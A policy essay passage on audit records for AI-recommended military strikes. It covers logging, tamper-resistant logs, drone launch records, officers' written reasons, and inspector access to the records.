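The most specific military proposal comes from the Australian Army article on The Cove. After each strike based on an AI recommendation, the unit would record the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. The unit would also flag data of unknown origin, data from an allied force, and models that had recently changed, and these flags would change what staff had to document. Higher headquarters would then review the combined records.

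This would give an auditor much more than the published American or NATO principles do, but it has two weaknesses. The unit that made the decision would create and hold the record, and the review would cover only strikes, so nobody could use it to calculate an override rate.

### When the data link fails

A system that sends every entry to a distant server will lose entries in combat, when enemies jam signals and destroy equipment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* calls reconstruction from partial information the hardest requirement for an audit record. Each device can keep its own numbered log and upload it when the link returns. If the numbers jump from 41 to 58, investigators at least know that 16 entries are missing.

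The enemy may also capture the device. In the late 1990s the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for this situation. The device authenticates each entry with a secret key, then uses that key to derive a new one and destroys the old one. Someone who captures the device can forge new entries but can't rewrite the earlier ones without detection.

An attack drone usually destroys its log when it hits the target. The launch station therefore has to record the software version, the search area, the time limit and the permitted targets before take-off. If the drone loses contact, an auditor can judge whether launching it was reasonable but may never learn why it chose one vehicle over another.

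Missile defence needs an exception to the rule that a strike can't proceed until its record is written. A ship's gun should log everything automatically, but it must still be able to fire at a missile when logging fails, for example because a disk is full.

### Reasons written for the auditor

Even an officer who knows that someone may read her reasons can paste the same sentence into sixty approvals a day, so the system should record most of the information automatically. Written reasons are worth the time mainly when sources conflict or the strike is likely to harm civilians, and a specific question works better than an empty box. If the officer must name the source showing that the building is still in military use, an auditor can check whether she opened it. In the garage case, the commander's "military use confirmed" fails this check because she opened no sources.

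Officers may also stop writing down their doubts if they fear that a prosecutor will read them. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares AI logs with aircraft "black boxes". International aviation rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings outside safety investigations, partly so that crews keep talking freely. Armed forces could similarly protect what officers tell safety investigators after a strike, so that officers can speak honestly about their mistakes. Criminal investigators would still have access to the automatic log, which would show which files each officer had opened.

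### Who may read the log

The most serious objection to keeping a complete log is that an enemy could steal it. The log would show which phones the military intercepts, where its informants are and how to fool the software, so a theft could get people killed. Identifying informants in the log only by code numbers, and storing their names separately, would reduce the damage. The military could also split the log between systems, although that would make it harder to reconstruct a strike.

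But secrecy can also make a good log useless. Cigna recorded how little time its doctors spent on each claim, and the public learned this only after reporters obtained the records. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the bombed school in Minab, Iran, as a target and whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). With a good log, anyone permitted to read it could answer both questions within minutes.

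Lawmakers may not get access even to finished findings. Representative William Keating proposed an amendment, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, that would require the release of an inspector general's evaluation of targeting in the US Southern Command area.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* notes that records are only an input to an audit, which also needs a defined scope, authority, independence and a way to correct the problems it finds. For strikes, a security-cleared inspector outside the chain of command should be able to open any log without the commander's permission, and the unit should have to respond to the findings. Storing the log with an outside office is not enough if that office has no right to read it.

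The public does not need to see individual files. A military could publish yearly figures for AI-recommended strikes, override rates, approvals made too quickly for the required checks to have been done, and known civilian deaths. An enemy would learn little from these figures, especially if they were published a year late. Outsiders would still need the inspector to confirm that the figures matched the logs, because the military would be reporting on its own conduct.
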